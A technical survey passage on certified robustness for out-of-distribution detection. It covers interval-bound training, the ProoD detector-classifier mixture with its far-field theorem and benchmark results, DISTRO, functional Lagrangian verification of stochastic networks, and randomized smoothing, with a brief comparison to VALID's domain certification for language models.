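IBP is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains that training usually uses interval bounds, which are loose but easy to optimise, and verification then uses tighter bounds. *Position* (2025), a paper about the limits of certified robustness, adds that both interval bounds and tighter convex relaxations need an extra training loss to give useful results, and that until very recently they worked for only a few kinds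 of architecture. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes a method that also uses the interval rules, but applies them to the range of parameters a model could have after training instead of a range of images.

The main change since GOOD has been to train on less than the full interval bound. SABR uses PGD to find a point in the ball with a high loss, then passes only a small box around that point through the network. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss under attack and the IBP loss. Neither method's training loss is a valid upper bound on the loss over the whole ball, so a verifier has to provide the certificate after training, but the weights can be less constrained. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Mao and colleagues at a radius of 2/255, SABR had a tightness of 0.182, compared with 0.803 for IBP training. SABR was also more accurate (75.6% against 63.0%)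 and certified more images (57.7% against 51.3%).

It is less clear how much progress there has been. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) automatically tuned several methods across the whole trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, whereas earlier papers had reported a single setting for each. Many of the earlier settings were poorly tuned, and recent advances looked considerably smaller in this comparison, especially at larger radii. No method was best everywhere. SABR generally did better where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certified results.

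Kaulen and colleagues and Mao and colleagues both certify that a labelled image keeps its correct class, so their results don't establish how SABR or MTL-IBP would perform on outliers. Meinke and colleagues used interval bounds on outliers again in ProoD, in 2021, but it is unclear whether anyone has tried the newer training methods on outliers. An outlier version of MTL-IBP would be simple to write down, as a weighted average of the ACET loss and GOOD's L(z; ε). It could help most where GOOD's guarantee is far below its result under attack, as on FashionMNIST, with 78.0% guaranteed and 96.5% under attack. On SVHN, the two figures are nearly equal for most outliers, so a tighter verifier could barely raise the guarantee.

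## A certified detector combined with an unrestricted classifier

CCU works with any classifier, but its certificates fail on perturbed photographs. GOOD gives useful certificates for these images, but it restricts the classifier network. ProoD (Provable out-of-Distribution detector), which Meinke and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2022, uses two networks. A small detector estimates how likely an image is to be in-distribution, and the certificate depends only on this detector, so the classifier can be any network.

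### The mixture and its bound

Let s_k(x) be the classifier's probability for class k, and q(x) the detector's probability that x is in-distribution. ProoD returns

p_k(x) = q(x) · s_k(x) + (1 − q(x))/K

This is CCU's formula with q(x) in place of the weight w(x). Instead of densities, ProoD uses a ReLU network with a single output g(x), the detector's score:

q(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−g(x)))

Rearranging the mixture gives

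p_k(x) = 1/K + q(x) · [s_k(x) − 1/K]

No softmax probability exceeds 1, so the bracket is at most (K − 1)/K. If p is an upper bound on q over a whole ball, then every image x in the ball satisfies

Conf(x) ≤ (K − 1)/K · p + 1/K

With ten classes, p = 0.1 gives a certificate of 0.19, and p = 0.5 gives 0.55.

The classifier needs no certificate because the bound already assumes the worst case, in which the classifier is 100% confident at the image where the detector's probability is highest. The bound therefore holds even if an attacker fully controls the classifier's output.

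On outliers that have not been adversarially modified, the low confidence comes mostly from the classifier. It is trained with the Outlier Exposure (OE) loss, so it might give a chimpanzee photograph a confidence of 12%. The final confidence is then at most 12%, whatever the detector returns. An attack can raise the classifier's confidence to nearly 100%, and then only the detector keeps the final confidence low. Meinke and colleagues call this redundancy the key idea of the method.

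### Training the detector

The detector trains first, on its own. Its loss is the average over in-distribution images x of

log(1 + exp(−g(x)))

plus the average over training outliers z of

log(1 + exp(ḡ(z)))

where ḡ(z) is the IBP upper bound on g over the l∞ ball of radius 0.01 around z. The in-distribution term has no ball, so nothing requires the detector to recognise a perturbed dog as a dog. Meinke and colleagues leave this out on purpose, because robustness around in-distribution images usually lowers accuracy. A single output also needs a single bound per outlier, where GOOD bounds the differences between all K² pairs of logits, so the cost does not grow with the number of classes.

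The weights of the output layer are all negative. If r_j(x) is the output of unit j in the last hidden layer, the score is

g(x) = b − Σ_j c_j r_j(x), with every c_j > 0

Writing c_j as an exponential and training the exponent enforces this. The last hidden layer uses ordinary ReLUs, so r_j(x) is never negative. Every active unit therefore counts as evidence that the input is an outlier, and an input that activates none of them gets the highest possible score, b.

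Over a ball, the score is highest when all the r_j are at their lower limits lo_j, so the IBP bound is

ḡ(z) = b − Σ_j c_j lo_j

Suppose that b = 3 and there are two units, with c = 1 and 2 and lower limits of 0.2 and 2.5. Then ḡ(z) = 3 − 0.2 − 5 = −2.2, which gives p = 0.10 and a certificate of 0.19. A low certificate here requires units that are provably on throughout the ball. In GOOD, a network can instead get a low certificate by turning units off until its output is constant.

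Meinke and colleagues report that GOOD's training sometimes fails, while training the detector is very stable. They attribute this to the detector's simpler binary problem. The negative weights probably help too, since they keep ḡ(z) from ever exceeding b. With b at its starting value of 3, the loss on an outlier is at most log(1 + exp(3)) ≈ 3.05, however wide the intervals are. GOOD needed a logarithm to keep its loss from growing too large.

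Training must still start gradually, so both ε and the weight on the outlier loss rise linearly from zero over the first 300 of 1,000 epochs on CIFAR. If the intervals were wide from the beginning, many units would have a lower limit of zero and pass no gradient back through the bound.

The network has only five layers, not counting pooling. On CIFAR-10, Meinke and colleagues tried ten architectures with five to eight layers and found no relation between a detector's size and its guaranteed AUC.

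### Why the detector stays frozen in the second stage

The second stage trains the classifier while the detector's weights stay fixed. It applies the OE loss to the final output p_k(x), so the classifier adapts to the detector. Meinke and colleagues call this semi-joint training.

If the second stage could change the detector, training would make the certificates useless. Suppose the classifier gives a dog photograph 100% for the right class. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 then raises the final probability from 0.55 to 0.91 and lowers the loss from 0.60 to 0.09. On an outlier where the classifier's output is already uniform, the final output is uniform for every q, so raising q doesn't increase the loss. The loss doesn't include the certified bound ḡ or anything else that would stop q from rising, so training would drive q towards 1 on all inputs. ProoD would then become an ordinary OE classifier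 with a certified upper bound of 100% on its confidence.

An already trained classifier can also be used in the mixture without the second stage. As with CCU, the mixture leaves every predicted label unchanged, so accuracy stays the same, but the guarantees are weaker than with semi-joint training. On Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine types of animal, the guaranteed AUC on flower photographs was 50.1% with a separately trained OE classifier and 57.5% after semi-joint training. On aircraft, the figures were 59.7% and 67.4%. On CIFAR-10, semi-joint training gained only one to two points for the sets of outliers that can be compared. Meinke and colleagues suggest the separate version for a deployed model that would be too expensive to retrain.

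### The bias shift

The detector's loss gives equal weight to in-distribution images and to worst-case outliers, as if half of all inputs were outliers, so q is low even on many in-distribution images. To correct this, Meinke and colleagues add a constant Δ to b between the first and second stages.

For a perfect detector, the shift has an exact meaning. Let p(x|in) and p(x|out) be the densities of the two kinds of input and P(in) and P(out) their prior probabilities. Bayes' rule gives

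exp(g(x)) = [p(x|in) · P(in)] / [p(x|out) · P(out)]

Adding Δ to g multiplies the right-hand side by exp(Δ), which is equivalent to multiplying the prior ratio P(in)/P(out) by exp(Δ) and leaving the densities unchanged. Since training assumed a ratio of 1, the new ratio is exp(Δ). A shift of 3 corresponds to about 20 in-distribution inputs for every outlier, or 4.7% outliers, and a shift of 5 corresponds to 0.7%. In CCU's notation, Δ is −log λ, so λ = 1 corresponds to no shift.

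The shift weakens the certificate. With Δ = 3, the certified score of −2.2 from the earlier example becomes 0.8, which raises the detector's probability from 0.10 to 0.69 and the bound on the confidence from 0.19 to 0.72.

In-distribution images also gain confidence, so the effect on the guaranteed AUC depends on which gains more. Take two dog photographs with a detector probability of 0.70. The classifier gives one of them 99% and the other 60%:

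| | q or p, Δ = 0 | q or p, Δ = 3 | Confidence or bound, Δ = 0 | Confidence or bound, Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier, certified maximum | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Dog, classifier at 99% | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Dog, classifier at 60% | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Both dogs provably rank above the outlier without the shift, but the second dog no longer does with it, because its confidence cannot exceed 60% while the bound on the outlier's confidence can reach almost 100%. The detector's own ranking of images does not change, since Δ raises every score equally. As Δ grows, q approaches 1 everywhere and the guarantee disappears.

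The shift can help separate unperturbed outliers from in-distribution inputs. Suppose the detector wrongly gives a dog an in-distribution probability of 0.05 and an outlier 0.5, while the classifier's confidence is 99% on the dog and 30% on the outlier. Without a shift, the combined confidence is 0.14 for the dog and 0.20 for the outlier. With Δ = 3, it is 0.56 for the dog and 0.29 for the outlier, so the dog correctly ranks higher.

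Meinke and colleagues had no real priors for their benchmarks, so they chose Δ by performance. They trained a classifier for each whole-number Δ from 0 to 6 and evaluated it on held-out training outliers. Among the models with a better clean AUC than OE, they took the one with the highest guaranteed AUC. If no model beat OE, they took the one with the best clean AUC. This gave Δ = 3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for Restricted ImageNet. They did not learn Δ during training, for the same reason that they kept the detector frozen.

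### Low confidence along rays

The negative weights are there mainly for the far field. Theorem 1 of Meinke and colleagues concerns the ray βx through a nonzero input x. The detector is a ReLU network, so the ray eventually enters a polytope that it never leaves. There the last hidden layer is an affine function of the input, and its output along the ray is

r(βx) = β · Ux + d

with U a matrix and d a vector of offsets. If Ux ≠ 0, then p_k(βx) → 1/K for every class k as β → ∞.

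The proof takes four steps. First, every r_j is the output of a ReLU and cannot be negative. If some component of Ux were negative, the corresponding r_j would fall below zero for large β, so all the components of Ux are at least zero. The features therefore cannot decrease along the last stretch of the ray. Second, Ux ≠ 0, so at least one component is strictly positive. Third, along this stretch the score is

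g(βx) = b − Σ_j c_j d_j − β · Σ_j c_j (Ux)_j

and the last sum is positive because every c_j is. Hence g(βx) → −∞ and q(βx) → 0. Fourth, the bound from the mixture gives p_k(βx) ≤ (K − 1)/K · q(βx) + 1/K for every class, so no class can end up above 1/K. The K probabilities add up to 1, so they must all approach 1/K. (The printed proof has the wrong sign in its logistic formula, but its next lines use the right one.)

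The argument does not depend on the classifier. The classifier is usually a ReLU network itself, and its own confidence goes to 100% along the same ray, but the factor q goes to zero and removes its contribution.

Both conditions on the output layer matter. If one weight were positive and its feature grew along the ray, the score could rise to infinity. If the last activation were a leaky ReLU, a feature could become increasingly negative, and multiplying it by a negative weight would also raise the score.

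### When the condition fails

As an example, the small network from the overconfidence theorem, with one input x and logits x and −x, can be combined with a detector that has one unit, r(x) = ReLU(x − 2), and the score g(x) = 3 − r(x). At x = 10, the score is −5, q is 0.007 and the confidence is 0.503, whereas the classifier alone has nearly 100% confidence. For negative x the unit is always off, so U = 0 and the score stays at 3. At x = −100 the confidence is therefore 0.976. Subtracting a second unit, ReLU(−x − 2), from the score brings the confidence close to 0.5 for large negative x as well.

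If Ux = 0, the detector's score is constant along the last stretch of the ray, and the confidence approaches some value above 1/K whenever the classifier's confidence goes to 100%. It still can't reach 100%, because the score is at most b + Δ for every input, which caps the confidence everywhere:

Conf(x) ≤ (K − 1)/K · 1/(1 + exp(−b − Δ)) + 1/K

This certificate covers the whole input space, but it is nearly useless. For ten classes, b = 3 and Δ = 3, it guarantees only that confidence is at most 99.8%. The value of b starts at 3 but may change during training.

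How often the condition fails depends on U. For CIFAR, the last hidden layer has 128 units and an image has 3,072 numbers, so in every region U maps a subspace of at least 2,944 dimensions to zero. If U is not zero, this subspace has volume zero, and almost every ray in the region satisfies the condition. If U is zero, as when all 128 units are off, the condition fails on the entire region. Meinke and colleagues write that the theorem ensures convergence in most directions, but this requires U to be nonzero in every outer region, which they don't prove. Regions where U is zero kept the confidence low in GOOD's networks, but in ProoD they would produce the highest score the detector can give.

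They searched for such directions with an attack that starts from a random point on a sphere of radius 100 and takes 20,000 gradient steps to increase g, returning to the sphere after each step. It then takes another 20,000 steps at radius 1,000. They scaled up the resulting direction and tracked q along it. The maximum of q over 100 such directions went to 0. Increasing g is a sensible way to look for inactive features, since the score is highest where they vanish. But a failed attack from 100 starting points doesn't prove the condition, which remains an assumption.

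CCU's far-field result is stronger than ProoD's. Its theorem holds in every direction and gives a distance R computable from the centres and widths of the mixtures. ProoD's theorem gives no such distance. If the score falls by 0.1 per unit of distance along one ray and by 0.001 along another, going from 3 to −5 takes 80 units on the first and 8,000 on the second, while no two CIFAR-10 images are more than 55.4 apart.

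If Ux ≠ 0 held for every nonzero x, there would be a distance bound. There are finitely many regions, and in each one that extends to infinity, the score would fall at no less than some positive rate. The smallest of these rates would be a lower bound in every direction, so some R would exist for every level above 1/K. This argument fails if Ux = 0 in even one direction, because the rates in neighbouring directions come arbitrarily close to zero. Even if R existed, computing it would require finding the slowest rate over an enormous number of regions.

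The Tübingen dissertation *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Classifiers* goes too far when it says that combining CCU and GOOD keeps all their strengths and "none of their weaknesses", because ProoD gives up CCU's explicit distance.

### Guaranteed AUCs at a radius of 0.01

The training outliers were OpenImages photographs for the two CIFAR datasets and, for Restricted ImageNet, ImageNet photographs from outside its nine classes. Training used none of the test outliers below. The detector alone uses q as its score, and the combined model uses its confidence. AUCs are in percent.

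| In-distribution (Δ) | Outliers | Detector alone: guaranteed | Detector alone: adversarial | Combined: guaranteed | Combined: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (3) | CIFAR-100 | 57.1 | 57.8 | 46.1 | 46.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (3) | SVHN | 65.6 | 66.4 | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (3) | Classroom photographs | 71.5 | 72.3 | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (3) | Smooth noise | 49.7 | 50.4 | 38.2 | 38.8 |
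| CIFAR-100 (5) | CIFAR-10 | 52.1 | 52.3 | 17.3 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (5) | SVHN | 58.2 | 58.4 | 19.7 | 19.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (5) | Classroom photographs | 66.9 | 67.1 | 22.5 | 23.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (5) | Smooth noise | 26.4 | 26.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet (4) | Flowers | 76.8 | 77.3 | 57.5 | 58.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet (4) | Aircraft | 89.3 | 89.6 | 67.4 | 67.9 |
| Restricted ImageNet (4) | Cars | 86.9 | 87.3 | 65.7 | 66.2 |
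| Restricted ImageNet (4) | Smooth noise | 74.0 | 74.8 | 52.7 | 53.5 |

The guaranteed and adversarial AUCs differ by at most 1.4 points, so each model's worst-case AUC is known almost exactly, and a more precise verifier could raise the guaranteed AUC very little. Meinke and colleagues suggest that GOOD's gaps are wider because an attack on GOOD has to raise the confidence of an essentially random class.

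OE classifiers with the same architectures kept at most 2.7% under attack in all twelve rows. To the knowledge of Meinke and colleagues, the Restricted ImageNet figures were the first worst-case guarantees for outliers at high resolution, and they are higher than those on CIFAR. Flowers are the hardest photographs in that group, which Meinke and colleagues attribute to the many in-distribution images of insects on flowers.

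In every row the detector alone has the higher guarantee. It ranks inputs without using the classifier, so the problem of the dog at 60% doesn't arise. But it separates unperturbed outliers poorly, with an AUC of only 62.9% between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and it doesn't classify anything.

Meinke and colleagues retrained a GOOD₈₀ model on OpenImages. Its guaranteed AUCs for CIFAR-10 were 47.1% on CIFAR-100, 43.4% on SVHN, 70.6% on classrooms and 72.9% on smooth noise. ProoD's guarantee is ten points higher on SVHN and 35 points lower on smooth noise. Meinke and colleagues describe ProoD's guarantees as comparable to GOOD's or slightly worse, which understates the difference on individual sets. ProoD's advantages over GOOD are its accuracy and its detection of unperturbed outliers.

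On CIFAR-10, ProoD's guaranteed AUCs are higher than those of the retrained ATOM and ACET models under attack on every set except smooth noise. Meinke and colleagues say that retraining did not cause the two models' weak results, because the released models did even worse. The released ATOM model for CIFAR-10 was worse on three of the four sets, but the released ACET model was not, and it was the only released model that stayed robust. On CIFAR-100, the retrained ATOM model did far better under attack than ProoD, though its classifier was much less accurate.

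These numbers depend on the training outliers and on Δ. With 80 Million Tiny Images in place of OpenImages, the selection rule gave Δ = 1 for CIFAR-100, and the guaranteed AUCs rose to between 23.1% and 33.9%. On CIFAR-10, Δ stayed at 3, the guaranteed AUC on smooth noise rose from 38.2% to 55.8%, and the other three fell by four to eleven points. Five runs with Tiny Images had standard deviations of 0.8 points on CIFAR-100 photographs and 2.9 on smooth noise, so most of these changes are larger than chance would produce.

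### What a guaranteed AUC below 50% means

A guaranteed AUC of 17.3% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 means that the CIFAR-100 photograph gets higher confidence than the CIFAR-10 outlier in at least 17.3% of pairs, whatever the attacker does within the radius. The guaranteed AUC for an OE classifier is 0%.

A detector that ignored the image and drew a random number would have an AUC of 50% under any perturbation, so a certified AUC below 50% can be a weaker guarantee than a random score provides. On CIFAR-100, the low certified values are not due to loose bounds, because an attack reduced the combined model's AUC to 17.4%, which is worse than chance. Under that attack, the outlier had confidence at least as high as the in-distribution photograph in 82.6% of pairs, so rejecting the least confident inputs would tend to reject in-distribution photographs before outliers. The combined model still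 did much better than OE, whose AUC was 0.2%.

Reversing the ranking would not help, because an attacker could then leave the outliers unperturbed and the detector would rank them incorrectly.

The large shift contributes to the low values on CIFAR-100. Adding 5 to an outlier's score raises a certified detector probability of 0.1 to 0.943, and the bound on the outlier's confidence with 100 classes is then 94.3%. A CIFAR-100 photograph provably ranks above this outlier only if its own confidence exceeds 94.3%.

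### Where the certificate ignores the classifier

The bound assumes the classifier is 100% confident, so a better classifier cannot lower it. Meinke and colleagues combined their CIFAR-10 detector with a ResNet-18 from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, that resists attacks on in-distribution images. This classifier is also fairly robust on outliers. Against CIFAR-100, its AUC under attack was 75.3% on its own and 75.6% with the detector. The guaranteed AUC of the combination was 14.3%, much lower than the 46.1% with the ordinary classifier. Each outlier has the same certificate with either classifier, so the difference must come from the in-distribution images. The robust classifier probably gives these images lower confidence, so fewer of them exceed the certificates.

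The same effect appears on uniform noise without a robust classifier. For CIFAR-10, the guaranteed AUC on noise was 35.0% and the adversarial AUC was 94.7%, by far the largest gap for this model. For the detector alone, both were 46.7%, so the interval bound on the detector is tight, and the gap arises because the attacks did not raise the classifier's confidence on noise. Either the classifier is stable around noise images or a better attack would succeed, and Meinke and colleagues lean towards the second explanation.

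A certificate for the classifier would close part of this gap. If s_max is a proved upper bound on the classifier's confidence in the ball, the mixture gives

Conf(x) ≤ 1/K + p · (s_max − 1/K)

With p = 0.69 and ten classes, s_max = 1 gives 0.72, as before, and s_max = 0.5 would give 0.38. An OE classifier on photographs would gain little from this, because attacks already raise its confidence close to 100%.

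### Extensions up to 2026

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) introduces DISTRO, which keeps ProoD's detector and mixture formula. To try to remove an attacker's changes, DISTRO adds Gaussian noise to the image and then denoises it with one step of a diffusion model, a network trained to denoise images, before passing it to the classifier. The far-field theorem still holds because it depends only on the detector.

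The results, averaged over several sets of outliers, follow the same pattern as the robust classifier. All are in percent.

| In-distribution | Model | Guaranteed AUC | Adversarial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 59.6 | 64.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | DISTRO | 59.5 | 83.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 37.7 | 43.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | DISTRO | 37.5 | 62.8 |

The denoiser raised the AUC under attack by 19 points on both datasets but did not change the guarantee. In discussing accuracy, Franco and colleagues note that the randomness of diffusion makes standard attacks much less effective, so the AUC under attack may overstate DISTRO's robustness. When they retrained the methods with the same architecture, DISTRO's guaranteed AUC was lower than ProoD's, at 59.9% against 63.4% on CIFAR-10 and 29.7% against 37.7% on CIFAR-100.

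The DISTRO paper criticises ProoD for needing a separate set of training outliers and for using IBP, whose bounds become unusable on large networks. The objection about outliers is fair, and Meinke and colleagues list it as a limitation. The objection about IBP applies less to ProoD than to GOOD, because ProoD needs interval bounds only for its detector, and a five-layer detector was enough even for Restricted ImageNet. DISTRO depends on the same detector for its l∞ guarantee.

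As of October 2026, DISTRO appears to be the only published method that extends ProoD itself, though others may exist. A similar division of labour has since appeared in language models. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, start from a chatbot that should answer only questions on one subject, such as health, and that a cleverly worded prompt can lead elsewhere. Their algorithm, VALID, pairs a large language model L with a small guide model G, trained only on text about the permitted subject. L proposes a response y to the prompt x, and VALID accepts it if

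log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ k · N

where L(y|x) and G(y) are the probabilities the two models give the response, N is its length in tokens and k is a fixed threshold. After T rejected proposals, the system declines to answer. For every prompt, the probability that it returns a particular response y is then at most

2^(kN) · T · G(y)

VALID can return y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), and it makes at most T attempts, so the probability that it returns y is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). If G gives each token of a ten-token response a probability of 0.01, then with k = 2 and T = 1 the bound is 0.04¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

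As in ProoD, the large model is unrestricted and the proof relies on the small one. ProoD's detector processes the image that the attacker has changed, whereas G never receives the prompt, so an attacker cannot influence G(y) and the proof needs no interval bounds. Unlike ProoD's guarantee, VALID's limits the probability of one given response. Emde and colleagues point out that adding up the bounds over all unwanted responses is intractable, because the number of such responses grows exponentially with length.

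## Certificates from verification after training and from random smoothing

GOOD and ProoD have useful certificates because training with interval bounds made those bounds tight. Interval bounds are mostly useless on a network trained in the usual way, even where its confidence is low. One way to certify such a network after training is to replace the interval bounds with a tighter calculation, which requires solving an optimisation problem for each image. Another is to average the network's output over many noisy copies of the input, so that a theorem about Gaussian noise applies to the averaged output, whatever the network.

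### Bounding an averaged prediction by optimisation

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, verify networks whose output is random. Monte Carlo dropout networks average their probabilities over random choices of units to switch off, and Bayesian networks average over random weights. The property to prove is that, for every input distribution in a stated set and every class k,

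E[softmax_k(y)] ≤ p_max

where y is the vector of logits, p_max is the permitted confidence, and the expectation covers the randomness of both input and network. If the set contains only the fixed images within ε of an outlier, this is GOOD's ball guarantee, extended to random networks.

Ordinary bound propagation covers every random outcome, so it bounds the confidence under the worst dropout pattern, not the average confidence. Suppose a two-class network has logits y and 0, and y comes from one hidden unit whose value is at most 4 anywhere in the ball. Dropout keeps the unit half the time, so at worst y is 4 or 0 with equal probability. The average confidence is then (0.982 + 0.5)/2 = 0.741, but the worst pattern gives 0.982.

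Berrada and colleagues tighten the bound with an auxiliary function λ. Let c(y) be the softmax probability of a class. Adding and subtracting λ(y) gives, for any λ,

E[c(y)] ≤ max over y of [c(y) − λ(y)] + max over x of E[λ(y) | x]

In the example, take λ(y) = 0.105 · y. On the interval from 0 to 4, c(y) − λ(y) is largest at y = 2, where it is 0.671. The average of y is at most 2, so the second term is 0.210. The bound is 0.881, which is better than 0.982 but still above the true 0.741. With λ equal to c itself, the first term vanishes and the second is exactly 0.741.

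A deep network gets one such function per layer, and repeating the same step splits the bound into a sum of maxima, each involving only one layer and its output. The functions act as Lagrange multipliers, hence the name functional Lagrangian. Berrada and colleagues prove that any choice of functions gives a valid bound and that the best choice gives the exact answer. Finding it is intractable in general, so they use linear functions in most of their experiments and improve the coefficients by gradient descent.

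The paper's numerical example contains an error. It gives an upper bound on the average of exp(−X), where X is a normal variable with centre 1 and standard deviation 1, truncated to values between 0 and 1. The paper's bound is 0.37, but the true average is about 0.61. The calculation takes the mean of X to be 1, although truncation lowers it to 0.54. With the correct mean, a linear function gives a valid bound of 0.66. The error does not affect the theorem.

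The final layer needs special treatment because the softmax is not linear. An exact algorithm tries every combination of logit positions, with each logit at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. Ten classes give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, which a cluster of processors can check in milliseconds. A hundred classes would give about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so this algorithm cannot certify a CIFAR-100 classifier.

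### Results on networks not trained for certification

The test networks were a small Bayesian network and LeNet, a small convolutional network, both trained on MNIST, and three larger VGG-style convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. All but the Bayesian network used dropout. The outliers were EMNIST letters and CIFAR-100 photographs. AUCs are in percent, and times are medians per image over 500 images, including the initial bound propagation.

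| Network | Radius | Guaranteed, bound propagation | Guaranteed, functional Lagrangian | Adversarial | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, MNIST | 0.01 | 55.4 | 65.0 | 86.9 | 79 |
| Bayesian, MNIST | 0.05 | 18.9 | 36.1 | 88.8 | 75 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.01 | 0.0 | 29.8 | 71.6 | 106 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.05 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 44.0 | 110 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 60.9 | 86 |
| VGG-32, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 25.8 | 64.7 | 123 |
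| VGG-64, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 67.4 | 420 |

For the convolutional networks, the optimisation gives a modest guarantee where there was none before. The guaranteed AUC is still well below the adversarial AUC, partly because the attacks are weak. The Bayesian network's adversarial AUC rises from 86.9% to 88.8% as the radius grows, but the true worst-case AUC cannot rise, because the larger ball contains the smaller one.

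The CIFAR-10 radius is also tiny. An ordinary image file stores each pixel value in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so any two different images stored this way are more than 0.001 apart. The certificates matter only if an attacker can feed the network values between those steps.

Networks trained with interval bounds have much stronger guarantees on the same pair of datasets. At a radius of 0.01, ten times larger, the retrained GOOD₈₀ has a guaranteed AUC of 47.1% and ProoD 46.1%. Their certificates also take only a pass or two through a network to compute, instead of minutes of optimisation. This is not a controlled comparison of the two ways of computing bounds, because the networks differ in other ways. But better bounds could not have closed the gap for every ordinary network, because the Outlier Exposure classifiers of Meinke and colleagues had an AUC near zero under attack at a radius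 of 0.01.

Berrada and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs bounds on every layer's values from another procedure, and that the final guarantee depends heavily on how tight those bounds are. They also acknowledge that it requires random quantities with a bounded range, so they cut off the Bayesian network's Gaussian weights at three standard deviations.

### Random noise instead of an attacker

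The same framework covers inputs with random noise. Berrada and colleagues bounded the average confidence of a fixed MNIST network when independent noise of at most 0.04 is added to every pixel of an outlier. The noise distribution is unknown except for its range and the condition that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. Bound propagation, which allows for the worst noise in every pixel at once, gave a guaranteed AUC of 5.4%. The framework gave 5.6% with linear functions and 23.2% with an added exponential term for the first layer, which took about 16 minutes per image.

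The tail condition excludes very little here. Any noise that averages zero and stays within 0.04 satisfies it with a standard deviation of 0.04, so using 0.04 instead of 0.1 would have given a bound at least as good. Independence helps because independent noise mostly cancels across the 784 pixels, while an attacker can push all of them in the direction that raises confidence. The 23.2% therefore applies to sensor noise but not to an attack.

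### Averaging a score under Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with its average over noisy copies of the input. If s_k(x) is the original probability of class k, the smoothed probability is

G_k(x) = E[s_k(x + δ)]

where δ adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Nothing in the definition depends on the architecture. The averaging alone limits how fast G_k can change. If G_k(x) = p, then for every x′ within Euclidean distance r of x,

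G_k(x′) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The proof looks for the worst possible classifier. Let q and q′ be the densities of the noisy copies of x and x′. The ratio q′/q depends only on how far a point lies in the direction from x to x′, and it grows in that direction. Draw a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction, and let S be everything on the far side. Place the boundary so that a noisy copy of x falls in S with probability p, and let c be the value of q′/q on the boundary. Now take any score h between 0 and 1 whose average at x is also p, and write 1_S for the function that is 1 on S and 0 elsewhere. Then

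∫ (1_S − h)(q′ − c · q) ≥ 0

because both brackets are at least zero inside S and at most zero outside. The part with c is zero, since 1_S and h have the same average under q. So the average of h at x′ is at most the probability that a noisy copy of x′ falls in S.

Only the coordinate along the direction from x to x′ affects that probability. Measured from x, the boundary of S is at −σΦ⁻¹(p), and the noisy copies of x′ are centred at r. They therefore fall in S with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), which is the bound. No tighter bound is possible when only p is known, because a classifier that outputs 1 on S and 0 elsewhere attains this one.

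Suppose a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier gives the chimpanzee photograph a confidence of 15%. Then Φ⁻¹(0.15) = −1.036. With σ = 0.12 and r = 0.06, the bound is Φ(−1.036 + 0.5) = 0.296, so no image within that distance gets more than 29.6%. Larger radii are much harder:

| Euclidean radius r | What the ball contains | Bound, σ = 0.12 | Bound, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.060 | a change of 0.06 in a single pixel value | 0.296 | 0.180 |
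| 0.217 | one brightness step in every pixel value | 0.781 | 0.274 |
| 0.554 | the l∞ ball of radius 0.01 | 0.9998 | 0.529 |

The last row is the usual CIFAR-10 radius for GOOD and ProoD, converted by the factor √3072 ≈ 55.4. At this radius, noise of 0.12 gives no useful bound, but noise of 0.5 gives one if the smoothed confidence is still 15%. However, noise of 0.5 obscures most of the image, so the model would lose confidence on dogs too.

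### Why the certificate holds only with a stated probability

A program cannot compute G_k(x) exactly, because it is an average over infinitely many noisy copies. Instead, the program draws n copies, averages their scores and adds a margin for sampling error. With n = 10,000 and ten classes, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, gives a margin of 0.021 that holds for all ten classes at once with probability 99.9%. If the largest observed average is 0.15, the program must use 0.171, and the certificate at r = 0.06 rises from 0.296 to 0.327. For each image, an unlucky draw of the noise can make the certificate wrong with probability up to 0.1%, so the expected number of wrong certificates among 1,000 certified outliers is at most one.

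The certificate also applies only to the smoothed model. It can hold even if the original network has 100% confidence on the chimpanzee itself, as long as the network's confidence is low on most noisy copies. A user who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed model, which runs the network on noisy copies of every input.

The average p is a crude summary of the noisy scores. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses the distribution of the scores to get a tighter certificate. A simple version of the idea shows why this suits outliers. The score is at most s unless a noisy copy exceeds s, and then it is at most 1, so

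G_k(x′) ≤ s + (1 − s) · P[Conf(x′ + δ) > s]

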